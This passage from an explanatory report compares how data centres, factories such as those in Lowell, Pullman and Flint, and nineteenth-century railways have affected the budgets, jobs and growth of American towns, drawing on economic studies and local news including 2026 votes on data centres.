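The imbalance was especially large in Morrow County, Oregon, which has about 11,000 people and has made tax agreements with Amazon since 2012. Blue Mountain Eagle's *Amazon seeks tax breaks for 5 new data centers* reports that the company's tax breaks there reached $47 million in a single year, more than $4,000 per resident. In 2023 local officials approved further tax breaks worth an estimated $1 billion for five more data centres, according to Fortune (2023).

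Two commissioners of the local port, which helped grant the tax breaks, were part-owners of a company that supplied fibre-optic services to Amazon's data centres. They abstained from one of the five votes on the incentives, and two state investigations looked into possible conflicts of interest, according to Northeast Oregon Now's *Big Property Tax Breaks Help Lure Big Companies to Morrow County*.

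Amazon owns close to half of Morrow County's taxable property by value and pays about a third of the taxes, the county assessor told the Hermiston Herald for *Eastern Oregon leaders praise data centers, look to future*. The company makes separate payments for schools, housing and other projects.

Towns can reduce their disadvantage by sharing what they know. The City of New Albany's *Data Center Toolkit* offers other councils a revenue calculator, sample contracts and a sample confidentiality agreement. Including the confidentiality agreement suggests that even a town with a strong position seems to accept some secrecy.

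### What schools did with money from wind farms

Like data centres, wind farms add a lot of taxable property to a rural area but few permanent jobs. They have spread across enough places for researchers to study them systematically. *School district revenue shocks, resource allocations, and student achievement* (Brunner, Hoen and Hyman, 2022) uses the date, location and capacity of every American wind installation from 1995 to 2016 to measure how school finances and pupils' results changed when turbines arrived.

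School districts received substantially more revenue. They spent much more on buildings and equipment but only a little more on day-to-day costs. Class sizes and teachers' salaries barely changed. Brunner and colleagues found no effect on test scores, and in Texas, where they could follow pupils for longer, no effect on high school completion or later outcomes.

In Berkeley Lab's *Study Sheds Light on Wind Energy Taxes and Schools*, Brunner says that better scores depend partly on having more teachers per pupil, and that tax policy would need to direct more of the money to staff. The researchers explain in The Conversation that state school finance laws often limit how districts can use the money. A district may be allowed to borrow against its larger tax base for a new building, while the state reduces its aid for running costs.

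Quincy's new high school fits this pattern. Like Loudoun County's construction spending, it is also a cautious use of revenue that could fall. Pupils and parents may value a theatre or a gym even if test scores don't rise. But the study is a good reason to doubt a developer's promise that more money for the school district will by itself improve education.

### How residents voted

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres. The side that wanted limits won 40 of 41, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) used a broader count and found that this side won 46 of 47 and received 73% of all votes.

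Some votes were about local bargains. In Ashville, Ohio, about 80% of voters rejected the village's terms for two data centres and a gas plant. In Perry, Ohio, 87% supported requiring hyperscale developers to provide a financial guarantee before they can get certain tax breaks. Janesville, Wisconsin, now requires a public vote on any project costing more than $450 million at a former General Motors site.

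Voters were less supportive of limits when the question was about procedure. In Lundry's count, measures against specific projects won an average of 79% of the vote, but five rules on reviews, zoning or public votes averaged only 51%. The restrictive side's one defeat was on a rule of this kind in Harwood, North Dakota, where 325 of 430 voters rejected independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. The rule would not have affected the data centre that Applied Digital was already building there, and the mayor has disputed that the result was a referendum on data centres, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026).

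Voters' most common worry about data centres seems to be their electricity bills. In a national survey that OpenAI paid for, 23% of registered voters named higher bills as their main concern, ahead of harm from AI and strain on the grid (15% each) and water use (13%), according to Lundry. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, also heard about utility bills at almost every door. Property tax deals don't address this worry, because a town can negotiate a larger payment for its schools but has little control over regional wholesale electricity prices.

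Many voters also felt excluded. In the same survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23% mentioned the data centres themselves. An opponent of Harwood's data centre quoted in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) said residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began, after the mayor had signed a confidentiality agreement.

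These results can't show what residents think after living with a data centre for years. None of the November measures was in Washington, Oregon, Iowa or North Carolina. More than half began as citizens' petitions, so those came from places where opponents were already organised. Still, exit polls found that about three-quarters of voters nationally opposed a data centre in their community, and in the CBS News poll 62% of Republicans did.

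Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, made the opposite choice on 1 December, allowing the city to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026). The ordinances they upheld also let the city lease the project to the developer's companies and accept payments in place of tax, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). Construction had already begun, so they were voting on the project's financial terms rather than on whether to have it.

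## How factories supported towns

Data centres have helped Quincy and The Dalles mainly by adding to the towns' public budgets. Factories also paid property tax, but they supported towns mainly through wages. Thousands of workers needed rooms, food and shoes, and other people moved in to provide them. A large plant could also attract suppliers, train people whom other firms later hired, and bring together enough employees to demand higher pay. All of these effects depended on the size of the workforce. Lowell, Pullman, Gary and Flint grew this way, and their residents also learned how much power a large employer could have over a town.

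### Lowell's boarding houses

In 1820 a few hundred people, most of them farmers, lived beside the Pawtucket Falls on the Merrimack River in Massachusetts. Investors from Boston opened a cotton mill there in 1823 and used the falling water to drive its machines. The settlement became a separate town, Lowell, in 1826, when it had about 2,500 residents. Around 1840, when the population was 20,796, the mills employed about 8,000 people, mostly young women from New England farms. By the 1850 census, the population had grown to 33,383.

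No town near Lowell's mills was large enough to house all the workers, so the companies built rows of boarding houses and took the cost of a woman's bed and meals out of her pay. Shopkeepers, farmers and tradesmen found work feeding and clothing the newcomers. A local workshop that made machinery for the mills went on to supply mills in other towns and to build railway locomotives, which gave Lowell a second industry and a large group of skilled mechanics.

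Some of the mill women's wages left town. Charles Dickens, who visited in 1842, reported in *American Notes* that 978 of the women had about $100,000 in a local savings bank, or roughly $100 each. Many stayed only a few years and took their savings home. The mills' profits went largely to shareholders in and around Boston.

The women worked about 73 hours a week, and the companies also set rules for their evenings. In 1834 about 800 of them walked out over a pay cut and lost. Two years later a larger number went on strike when the companies raised the charge for board, and several companies gave way. The higher charge amounted to another pay cut for the women, and the companies could impose either because they were both employer and landlord.

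### Pullman and Gary

George Pullman, who made railway sleeping cars, began building a town for his workers on open land south of Chicago in 1880. It had brick houses with gas and running water, a park and a library, and it was much cleaner than most working-class districts. By 1893 about 12,000 people lived there and his factory employed about 5,500. The company owned every house, did not let tenants buy their homes, and could evict them with ten days' notice.

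When a depression began that year, the company cut wages by about a quarter but did not lower rents. A federal commission later found that the rents were 20% to 25% higher than for similar homes in Chicago. For a worker who earned $40 a month and paid $14 in rent, a 25% pay cut would reduce the money left after rent from $26 to $16, a fall of 38%. Jennie Curtis, a seamstress at the works, said the company had made her pay the rent her father owed when he died.

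The workers went on strike in May 1894, and railway workers across the country refused to handle Pullman cars. The federal government sent in troops, about 30 people died in the violence, and the strike failed. Four years later the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell its housing.

United States Steel was more cautious when it founded Gary, Indiana, in 1906. It laid out the streets and built some houses, mainly for managers and skilled workers, but left much of the rest to private builders. The population grew from 16,802 in 1910 to 100,426 in 1930. Many labourers, including recent immigrants, crowded into shacks and lodging houses outside the planned district, and smoke from the mill reached everyone. Twelve-hour shifts were common. Soldiers occupied the town during a national steel strike in 1919. US Steel rented homes to a smaller share of its workers than Pullman had, but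 most families in Gary still had no comparable employer to turn to.

### Flint's suppliers and its union

Flint, Michigan, made horse-drawn carriages before it made cars, so its workers could already build bodies, wheels and springs. A local wagon maker bought the Buick car company in 1903 and moved it to Flint. William Durant, another Flint carriage manufacturer, took over Buick and used it to found General Motors (GM) in 1908. Buick's orders persuaded Weston-Mott, an axle maker, to move from Utica, New York, and a new firm in Flint made the spark plugs. The town's population rose from 13,103 in 1900 to 156,492 in 1930.

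Builders in Flint could not keep up with the demand for housing, and around 1910 some workers were living in tents. In 1919 GM built about 950 houses in a district called Civic Park, with deeds that barred Black families. The company's managers also went into politics. After Flint elected a Socialist mayor in 1911, Charles Stewart Mott of Weston-Mott ran against him the next year and won.

By 1936 GM employed more than 40,000 people in Flint. On 30 December that year, workers who wanted a union sat down inside the body plants and refused to leave. One of these plants held dies, the heavy steel moulds that shaped body parts for GM cars sold across the country, so stopping work there could halt much of the company's production. A judge, Edward Black, ordered the strikers out, and the union then discovered that he owned GM shares worth more than $200,000.

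GM agreed to recognise the United Auto Workers after a 44-day strike, and US Steel recognised a steelworkers' union a few weeks later. In 1948 GM agreed to raise pay in line with prices and to add a yearly increase for productivity, and in 1950 it agreed to company pensions. The GM agreements shifted some of the income from each car from shareholders elsewhere to people who lived near the plants.

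*Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) estimates from old opinion surveys that union households earned roughly 10% to 20% more than similar non-union ones. But unions did not raise pay everywhere. DiNardo and Lee (2004) compared workplaces where a union had narrowly won or lost a recognition vote between 1984 and 2001, and found almost no difference in wages. A union that wins one close vote at an ordinary workplace has much less bargaining power than the car workers had in 1937.

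### Counties that won a plant and counties that just missed

A list of famous factory towns leaves out the places where a factory opened and little else followed. It also doesn't show how much a town would have grown without its factory. Companies choose factory sites as carefully as data centre sites, so comparing counties that got a factory with all other counties is misleading here too.

To get round this, Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti (2010), in *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers*, used *Site Selection*, a magazine for company property managers. Its articles named the county that had won a large new plant and the one or two that had narrowly lost. The researchers studied 47 factory openings, mostly from the 1980s and early 1990s, and measured what happened to total factor productivity at factories that were already there. Total factor productivity is how much a plant produces from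 a given amount of labour, machinery and materials.

In the seven years before a plant opened, productivity followed similar trends in the winning and losing counties. Five years after the opening, it was 12% higher in the winning counties. That was worth about $430 million a year in extra output per county, almost as much as the new plant itself produced. Productivity stopped falling in the winning counties but continued to fall in the losing ones, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have missed the effect.

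Pay for comparable workers also rose by 2.7%, although this estimate is only marginally significant. The number of manufacturing plants rose by about 12.5%. The gains were larger in industries that often exchange workers with the new plant's industry. Buying from the new plant or selling to it made little difference, which suggests that skills and ideas spread mainly as people changed jobs. Greenstone and colleagues found no clear gain after ten openings in retail and wholesale trade.

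The effect varied widely between openings. Of the 45 for which the study gives separate estimates, 13 led to a statistically significant gain in productivity and nine to a significant loss. The 12% average also gives more weight to large plants. When every existing plant counts equally, the gain after five years is 0.65% and could easily be zero, though the authors warn that this version of their model may be faulty.

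Later researchers had trouble finding an effect as large in a wider set of openings. Patrick and Partridge, in *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers*, a set of preliminary results from 2020, repeated the calculation with the original plants and then added others:

| New plants | Comparison counties | Productivity gain after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 50, from the original study | Runners-up | About 9% |
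| The same 50 | Similar counties 100 to 250 miles away | About 17% |
| 100 large plants | Similar counties | About 4%, not significant |
| 550 large plants | Similar counties | About 2% |
| 500 plants chosen at random from the larger new ones | Similar counties | About 1%, not significant |

The original plants do well against either comparison group, so the choice of runners-up does not explain the first result. The choice of plants matters more. None of the five gains was statistically significant under Patrick and Partridge's preferred method. Their 2022 working paper, *Agglomeration Spillovers and Persistence*, reports "little evidence" that the average heavily subsidised plant makes its neighbours much more productive, but some evidence that winning counties still had a larger share of national manufacturing twenty years later.

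Another working paper from the same year, *Propagation and Amplification of Local Productivity Spillovers*, does find that large openings raise productivity at nearby plants, and also at plants hundreds of miles away whose owners have another plant near the new one. The effect therefore seems real in some cases, but a council that attracts a typical large factory should not count on 12%.

### Wartime plants and the Tennessee Valley

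Productivity is only indirectly connected to residents' earnings. Garin and Rothbaum (2025) studied earnings directly in *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development and Economic Mobility*. During the Second World War, the US government paid for many new factories and put some of them well away from major cities for security. Commercial prospects therefore mattered less in choosing sites than they would have for a private company. Garin and Rothbaum compared counties that received large plants of this kind with similar counties that did not.

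The host counties kept more manufacturing jobs, with relatively high wages, for decades after the war. Men born there before the war earned about $1,200 (2.5%) more a year as adults, in 2020 dollars, than men from the comparison counties. The sons of poorer parents gained more. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having well-paid jobs nearby once they were adults, rather than from better schools or healthier childhoods.

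This evidence bears most directly on the benefits a town is promised from a factory, because it follows people who already lived there. Those benefits also depend on there being enough jobs to give a local child a fair chance of getting one.

Kline and Moretti (2014), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that has built dams and supplied electricity in a poor region of the South since 1933. They compared TVA counties with similar ones elsewhere, including places where Congress considered creating such an agency but never did. Between 1940 and 2000, manufacturing employment grew roughly 5% to 6% faster per decade in the TVA counties. These gains continued after federal subsidies shrank, while an early gain in farm employment reversed.

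Patrick and Partridge note that the lasting increase in manufacturing came at the expense of other parts of the country. Kline and Moretti concluded that the dams and roads made American industry more productive, but that losses elsewhere cancelled out the further benefits of factories clustering in the valley. The difference between gross and net jobs therefore applies nationally as well as locally.

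A dam, like a data centre, is expensive to build and needs few people to run. But the TVA's dams supplied electricity that factories could use, whereas a data centre uses electricity that another employer might have wanted. A data centre would have a similar effect only if the power lines built for it left spare capacity for other firms.

### More machinery for each worker

A town that turns down a data centre in the hope of a factory may not get one like GM's. The most expensive new factories in the United States make computer chips, and they need far more equipment per worker than a car plant did in the 1930s. In 2022 the American chip industry invested about $100,000 per employee, compared with $16,000 in manufacturing as a whole, according to *Where the CHIPS Fall*, a working paper by Wu and Liu that the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston published in August 2026.

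Wu and Liu studied Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix. Two chipmakers, TSMC and Intel, have committed about $300 billion to plants there through the 2030s, with large federal subsidies. For each of 11 industries, Wu and Liu compared the county with a weighted mix of counties that had a similar number of jobs in that industry and no chip investment above $10 billion. They measured changes from April 2021, when TSMC broke ground.

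| Industry | Average gain, 2021 to 2025 | Gain in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing | No measurable change | About 1,300 fewer jobs, not significant |
| Two construction industries | 9,700 jobs | 14,900 jobs |
| Eight supplier industries | 7,100 jobs | 11,600 jobs |
| Total for construction and suppliers | 16,800 jobs | 26,500 jobs |

TSMC had hired more than 3,000 people in Arizona by early 2025, but Intel was cutting its workforce there at the same time, so the county's total did not rise. A county without an older chipmaker might have seen a gain. More than 80% of the supplier jobs were in wholesale trade and technical services, such as selling equipment and helping to install it. Specialised suppliers move production only when enough local plants will buy from them, and until then chipmakers import much of what they need. Axle makers moved to Flint because enough plants there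 would buy from them, but Phoenix does not yet have enough chip plants to attract specialised suppliers in the same way.

These results mainly describe the construction phase, because the companies had spent less than a quarter of the $300 billion. The pandemic could also have affected Phoenix differently from the comparison counties, although Wu and Liu checked whether remote work or migration explained the gains and found no sign that either did. The supplier figures are less certain, because only four of the eight industries passed the more lenient of two statistical tests.

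Federal grants for chip plants came to about $550,000 for each of the 26,500 jobs gained by 2025, or close to $1 million with tax credits. Earlier studies of government stimulus estimated the cost of a job at between $22,000 and $125,000. More than half of the jobs gained were in construction. Dividing the grants and tax credits by the 11,600 supplier jobs alone gives about $2.2 million each, although hiring at the unfinished plants should bring this down. Congress was more concerned with securing the supply of chips than with creating jobs, but the figures suggest that subsidising factories can be an expensive way to create them.

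### Two projects in De Soto

De Soto, Kansas, is a town of about 7,000 people near Kansas City. It had an army ammunition plant whose workforce grew and shrank with America's wars until the plant closed in the 1990s, according to Straight Arrow's *The big reason small cities want data centers*. Panasonic opened a factory on the site in July 2025 to make batteries for electric cars, and Beale Infrastructure began building a data centre next to the site in April 2026.

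| | Panasonic battery plant | Beale data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Announced investment | About $4 billion | More than $3 billion |
| Permanent jobs expected | 3,000 to 4,000 | At least 50 |
| Electricity | 110 to 170 megawatts | 600 megawatts |
| Investment per permanent job | $1.0 million to $1.3 million | About $60 million |
| Permanent jobs per megawatt | 18 to 36 | Less than 0.1 |

The investment and electricity figures for Panasonic come from the Kansas Department of Commerce's *Panasonic project announcement* and Flatland's *Can Panasonic Help Kansas Be Saudi Arabia of Clean Energy*. The 600-megawatt figure for Beale comes from Straight Arrow. Beale and its electricity company had not publicly disclosed a total by June, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *A second major data center project has been proposed in De Soto*.

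The gap in jobs is probably smaller than the table shows. *At what cost and at what benefit?* (Schoenig, 2026) reports that Beale promises more jobs in later phases. The company has also increased its planned floor area from 1.14 million to nearly 2.9 million square feet, according to KCUR's *De Soto’s data center project doubled in size from initial designs* (2026). At JLARC's ratio of one worker for every 5,000 square feet, the full campus would need about 580 people, including contractors, which is still only about one job per megawatt.

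The jobs at Panasonic's De Soto battery plant are not certain either. When the plant opened with about 1,100 employees, an executive expected it to have 4,000 in about 18 months, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Panasonic officially opens De Soto battery plant*. Then Congress and the Trump administration withdrew support for electric cars, and sales fell. In June 2026 the plant had 1,800 employees, according to KCUR's *Panasonic's De Soto plant will shift to start making AI data center* (2026). Kansas gave the project nearly $830 million in tax credits, which is about $208,000 per job if the plant reaches 4,000 employees and $461,000 per job at 1,800.

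### Payroll and housing

The City of De Soto expected that a single Panasonic worker could afford $1,000 to $1,300 a month in rent at 30% of income, according to its *Panasonic Electric Vehicle Battery Facility*, which implies pay of about $40,000 to $52,000 a year. At that pay, the 1,800 employees would earn between $72 million and $94 million a year in total. Beale's 50 employees would earn $5 million if they were paid $100,000 each, as in Virginia. Even 580 workers at that rate would earn $58 million, less than the estimated payroll of the half-finished battery plant.

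As in Lowell and Flint, the factory's workers need homes. De Soto, a town of 7,000, estimated that they would require 2,300 to 2,500 by 2026. KCUR (2025) reported new housing projects soon after the Panasonic factory opened. But a couple on Panasonic wages could afford a house for up to about $380,000, and the average asking price in De Soto was $450,000 in April 2023. Panasonic's workers can drive in from cheaper parts of the Kansas City area and spend their pay there, while Lowell's mill workers had to live within walking distance. A town therefore receives less of the payroll from a modern factory than it did from an old one.

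The data centre would help the city budget more than the factory does. De Soto charges a fee on every kilowatt-hour sold in the city and also collects sales tax on electricity. Mayor Rick Walker told Straight Arrow that Beale's project would bring in about $10 million a year from the fee and the tax, more than the city's annual spending of $8.8 million. The $10 million is also twice the estimated payroll of the data centre's first 50 employees. Walker likes the small staff because the data centre will not compete with Panasonic for workers. He wants to use the money for a community centre costing $30 million to $40 million.

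### Suppliers

An economic study for the state predicted that Panasonic's 4,000 jobs would lead to another 4,000 at suppliers and local businesses, a local multiplier of 1. That figure is for gross jobs. Phoenix's experience suggests that many of the supplier jobs will be in sales and technical support unless more battery plants open nearby. Beale will buy some maintenance and security locally, but its largest regular purchase will be electricity. De Soto collects a fee on that electricity, but the purchase will create few jobs for residents.

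The battery plant may gain more from data centres than from cars over the next few years. Panasonic plans to make data-centre batteries in De Soto, with the first expected between mid-2028 and early 2029. It wants its worldwide sales to data centres to grow from nearly $2 billion to $6.2 billion a year by fiscal 2029, according to KCUR. If this work keeps a few hundred people employed at the factory, it will support more local jobs than the 50 Beale has promised. De Soto would benefit even if all the data centres were in other states.

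### Skills

Panasonic was looking for at least 300 more workers in February 2026 and held a hiring event for entry-level jobs, according to The Lawrence Times' *De Soto Panasonic battery plant nearing 50% production, second wing underway* (2026). Someone without experience can therefore start at the plant and learn to run or repair automated machinery. Data centre technicians often need training in networks or electrical systems before they are hired.

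The number of workers who later leave also matters, because the productivity gains that Greenstone and colleagues measured seem to have spread through workers changing jobs. If a tenth of the staff left each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, 180 people would take their skills from the battery plant to other employers, compared with five from a data centre with 50 staff. Those five would be well trained, but outside Northern Virginia they might have to move to find another employer who needed them.

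### Bargaining power

Neither workforce in De Soto is in the same position as Flint's workers in 1937. Only about 6% of American private-sector workers now belong to a union, and Kansas law does not let a union and an employer require everyone at a workplace to pay dues. But the factory's 1,800 workers would have some leverage if they organised, because they could stop the production lines. A data centre's servers keep running when the technicians go home, and a company with several sites may be able to move some of the work elsewhere. Data centre staff could still disrupt the service by refusing to make repairs, but this would take longer to have an effect.

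Construction workers have more leverage over a data centre than its other workers do, because delays are expensive and electricians are scarce, as contractors in Abilene found. They lose this leverage when construction ends.

For permanent residents, the council has to do much of the bargaining that a union did in Flint, and it has the most power before it approves a project. Digital Realty, which wants to build a $7.5 billion data centre campus beside the battery plant, has offered De Soto households up to $1,000 a year in property tax and utility credits for ten years. The company would also get back 80% of the new property tax to cover some of its costs. In November the council postponed its decision so that members could read the 150-page agreement, according to the Tonganoxie Mirror's *De Soto city council postpones step toward $7.5 billion data center campus* (2026).

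Beale's project is already under construction despite residents' objections to its larger size. Residents will get some compensation, because the city tied the company's payments in place of property tax to floor area. With the bigger buildings, those payments will total $163 million for the city and $78 million for the school district, a Beale spokesperson said in a Johnson County Post story that KCUR republished.

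## How railways supported towns, and what towns paid for them

Railways employed people, as factories did, but they changed towns mostly by making it cheaper for nearby farms and businesses to buy and sell. Abilene, where the first Stargate campus now stands, began as a railway town.

### The founding of Abilene

In 1880 the seat of Taylor County, Texas, was Buffalo Gap, and the Texas and Pacific Railway was building west towards it. Several ranchers met the man who chose the company's route and townsites, and agreed with him that the line would bypass Buffalo Gap and cross the north of the county, where the ranchers owned the land, according to Waymarking's *Abilene TX Population 117063*.

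Trains reached Abilene, Texas, in January 1881, and the station opened in a boxcar on 28 February, according to the Texas Historical Commission's *The Texas & Pacific Railway* (1968). The railway advertised the town as the "Future Great City of West Texas". At an auction in March, buyers bought 317 building plots in two days for $51,360, or about $162 each, according to Abilene Visitors' *Downtown Abilene's Historic Buildings*.

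Abilene's early growth came partly from Buffalo Gap, a town about a dozen miles away that lost population. In 1883 Buffalo Gap also lost an election over which town should be the county seat, and some residents tried to overturn the result by force, according to the local history site TXGenWeb.

The railway did not guarantee steady growth either. Abilene's population grew only from 3,194 in 1890 to 3,411 in 1900, then rose to 9,204 by 1910, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Thirteenth Census of the United States Taken in the Year 1910* (1913). The railway was there throughout, so the jump after 1900 must have had other causes as well, although a town without a railway would have struggled to grow so fast.

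### Builders, repair shops and cheaper freight

Building a railway brought a town less work than building a data centre does now, because the crews moved on with the track. By the end of 1881 the Texas and Pacific's tracklayers had reached Sierra Blanca, about 350 miles beyond Abilene. The data centre builders in Abilene expect to be there for about three and a half years.

Most stations needed only a few permanent staff. The large railway employers were the workshops that built and repaired locomotives, and only a small number of towns had them. The Pennsylvania Railroad founded Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 1849 as a site for such workshops, which made it in effect a factory town. The Altoona workshops employed about 15,000 people in the 1920s.

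Towns paid to attract railway repair shops. Moberly, Missouri, issued bonds to buy 200 acres for a railway that put its shops there. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Jarrolt v. Moberly* (1880) that the bonds were void, so an Illinois investor who had sued for the interest got nothing.

Cheaper freight benefited far more people than railway wages did. Suppose wheat sells for $1 a bushel in a distant city, and a farmer pays 50 cents a bushel to send it there by wagon and boat. If a railway cuts that cost to 10 cents, a farmer who sends 1,000 bushels a year earns another $400. Tools and timber from the city also become cheaper. The farmer can spend the extra money in the nearest town, giving its shops and grain merchants more business.

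### Market access

Economists measure this benefit with market access, which is the number of people a place can trade with, counting distant or hard-to-reach people for less. In a simplified form:

market access = sum over all other places of (population ÷ trade cost^θ)

The trade cost is the delivered price of goods divided by their price at the start of the journey, so a cost of 1.1 means transport adds 10% to the price. The exponent θ sets how quickly trade falls as transport becomes more expensive.

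For example, suppose a town trades with one city of 100,000 people and θ is 4. If carrying goods to the city by wagon doubles their price, the town's market access is 100,000 ÷ 2⁴, or 6,250. A railway that cuts the trade cost from 2 to 1.1 raises it to about 68,300, nearly eleven times as much. If a river already kept the trade cost at 1.2, the town's market access would be about 48,200 without the railway, and the railway would raise it by only 42%.

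The formula covers the whole transport network, so a new line hundreds of miles away can help a town by linking its existing railway to another city. Railway companies, like data centre companies, preferred places that were already growing. To account for this, *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) compared counties with similar amounts of new track but different gains in market access, much of which depended on construction elsewhere.

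Between 1860 and 1880, a county whose market access rose by one standard deviation more than another's had about 20% more growth in a measure called county productivity. This is the surplus left after subtracting manufacturers' spending on materials, labour and capital from their revenue. Spending on labour rose by a similar percentage. The factories grew but did not become much more efficient. On average they spent about 80 cents for each dollar of revenue, so if a county's manufacturers increased their sales from $100,000 to $120,000, their surplus would rise from $20,000 to $24,000.

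Some towns could lose trade when a railway arrived. A river town might have been the only convenient market for nearby farms, and the railway gave those farms other places to trade.

### Did the railway or the town come first?

Atack, Bateman and colleagues, in *Did Railroads Induce or Follow Economic Growth?*, studied 278 Midwestern counties that had no railway in 1850. By 1860, 195 of them had one. Population density in those 195 counties had more than doubled in the 1840s, before the railway arrived, while it rose 75% in the counties that still had no railway in 1860.

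In the 1850s, the share of people living in towns rose by 3.7 percentage points more in counties that gained a railway than in those that did not. Atack and colleagues calculate that railways caused more than half of the urban growth in the sample during that decade. The effect on population density was only about 3% and not statistically significant. Railways therefore seem to have drawn people into towns more than they brought new people to the county, which makes sense because traders and warehouses gathered near stations.

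The figures for the 1840s weaken this result. The urban share had risen by 5.5 points in the counties that later got a railway and by about 0.3 points in the others. That gap is wider than the 3.7-point gap in the following decade, so the same comparison would have found a larger "effect" before any of these counties had a railway. However, people may have moved early to towns where they expected a line, and adjusting for earlier growth barely changed the estimate.

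They also predicted railway access from the federal government's surveys of 1824 to 1838. Counties on a straight line between the two ends of a surveyed route were more likely to get a railway in the 1850s. This method gave larger but imprecise estimates of the effects. Railways probably made Midwestern towns grow, but the "more than half" figure is uncertain.

*Railroads and Local Economic Development* (Haines and Margo, 2006), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, found that rail access had mostly small effects in the 1850s. It increased urban living and service work, but crop yields and the share of land that farmers had improved fell.

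Further west, on the Plains, railway companies often built their lines before there were any towns and then decided where the towns would be, as Quartz describes. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* cites the historian Richard White's argument that the transcontinental railways were built far ahead of demand and had to create it through advertising. Abilene fits this pattern much better than the Midwestern one.

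### What railways were worth to the country

In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how much worse off the United States would have been in 1890 without railways. He calculated what it would have cost to carry the same goods by river, canal and wagon, and assumed that farmers would have abandoned land too far from water. He put the loss at 2.7% of national output, which was surprisingly small for an invention that people credited with transforming the country.

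*Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2016) reached a similar figure from land prices. Farmland is worth more when crops are cheap to ship, so its price should reflect much of the railways' benefit to agriculture. The paper estimated that removing the railways would have cut the total value of American farmland by 60%. That would have been a large loss for farm owners, but spread out as a yearly loss of income, it was only 3.2% of national output.

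Hornbeck and Rotemberg argue that both methods miss the gains in manufacturing. Fogel assumed that businesses already use the right amount of labour and materials, so moving a worker changes little. But if a factory gets $100 of revenue from its last $80 of spending, it is too small, and anything that makes it expand adds $20 of value. Expensive loans may be one reason factories stayed too small.

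| Estimate | What it counts | National loss without railways in 1890 |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel | Higher transport costs and abandoned farmland | 2.7% |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Lower farmland values | 3.2% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same population | Lost production worth more than it cost | 5.5%, on top of Fogel's 2.7% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, smaller population | The same, if fewer people had lived in the country | 27% |

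The 27% figure depends on the assumption that immigration would adjust and the population would fall until each remaining worker was as well off as before. A country with fewer people produces less, so much of this loss reflects a smaller economy rather than lower living standards. The 5.5% figure is a better guide to how much railways benefited people already living there.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg also estimate that the $8 billion invested in railways returned 48% a year to society, and that the railway companies received only 7% of that return. For every $100 invested, the companies kept a little over $3 a year, while farmers, manufacturers and others gained nearly $45. This gave governments a reason to subsidise some lines that private investors would not build.

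### Land grants and county bonds

Between 1850 and 1871 railways received more than 175 million acres of public land, an area larger than Texas, Quartz reports. They could sell the land to settlers, who would then become their customers. The government sometimes asked for services in return for land. The Illinois Central had to carry federal employees and property free of charge, an obligation that lasted through the Second World War, according to *When Quincy Faced Bankruptcy* (Hull, 2024).

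Cities and villages competed for railways with their own money. Baltimore provided about $20 million in loans, share purchases and guarantees, while rural townships gave what they could to bring a line through their village instead of the next one, as Goodrich and Segal describe. The law allowed much of this aid. In *Railroad Company v. County of Otoe* (1872), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state could let a county give bonds to a railway outside the county, even in another state, if the railway provided a useful connection.

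Beard's *Local Aid to Railroads in Iowa* explains how counties became the main source of local aid there. Iowa's 1846 constitution limited state debt to $100,000 and barred the state from owning company shares. In 1853 the state's supreme court ruled that counties could still borrow for railways, because "road" in an existing law included railways. By the end of that year, thirteen counties had voted for railway bonds.

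Counties usually gave railways bonds rather than cash, and received shares in return. The bonds typically lasted 20 years and paid 7% to 10% interest, and the railway sold them to investors in the East. Suppose a county issued $100,000 of 20-year bonds at 8% and the railway sold them for 80 cents on the dollar. The railway would have $80,000 to build with, while the county's taxpayers would owe $8,000 a year in interest and $100,000 at the end, or $260,000 in all. If the railway failed, the shares would be worthless but the county would still owe the money.

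The conditions attached to the money mattered as much as the amount. Voters in Cedar County, Iowa, approved $50,000 in bonds, to be issued only once trains were running through the county. The county judge, a railway enthusiast, issued $20,000 of the bonds before any track existed there, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. The project collapsed and its promoter disappeared with the money.

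Jasper County, at the other extreme, demanded that the railway spend $40,000 in the county before receiving $40,000 in bonds. This protected taxpayers, but a company that could raise the money elsewhere had less need of the bonds. Black Hawk County's arrangement was the most sensible of the three, because it agreed to release $200,000 in stages as the work advanced. Caldwell County, North Carolina, has a similar safeguard, paying Google grants only after the company proves it has met its targets.

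By January 1856 Iowa had only 68 miles of working railway, despite all the bonds. Voters in several counties then began to reject new bonds.

### Quincy, Illinois

Some towns got a railway and still had financial trouble. Quincy, Illinois, bought $200,000 of shares in the Northern Cross Railroad with its own bonds, and by 1856 it had a connection to Chicago. The city had grown from 2,319 people in 1840 to about 13,000 in 1858, for much of that time as a river port.

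Quincy kept spending on railways, and in 1869 its voters approved $500,000 in bonds for a line from the opposite bank of the Mississippi to a little-known place in Nebraska. The state had not properly authorised the vote, but Orville Browning, a Quincy lawyer, went to the convention that was writing a new state constitution and secured a clause that made the bonds valid. A taxpayer sued to stop the payments and lost.

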